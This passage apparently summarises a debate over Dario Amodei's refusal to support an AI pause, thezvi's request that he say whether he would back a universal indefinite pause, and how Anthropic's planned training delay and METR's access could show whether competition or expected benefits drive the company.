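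Amodei sincerely fears what AI could do, but he does not favour stopping. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Such a pause would remove the competition, so his answer would help show whether he is going ahead because of competition or mainly because he thinks the benefits are worth the danger, which is the motive Matthew Barnett attributes to AI developers in general.

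Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security and safety work by January. If it does so while Google or OpenAI is clearly ahead, fear of the danger will be a more convincing explanation, because the company will have more to lose by waiting and will already have sold its shares. If training starts on time, that will reveal little, since the work may simply be finished. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so METR could at least confirm the dates.
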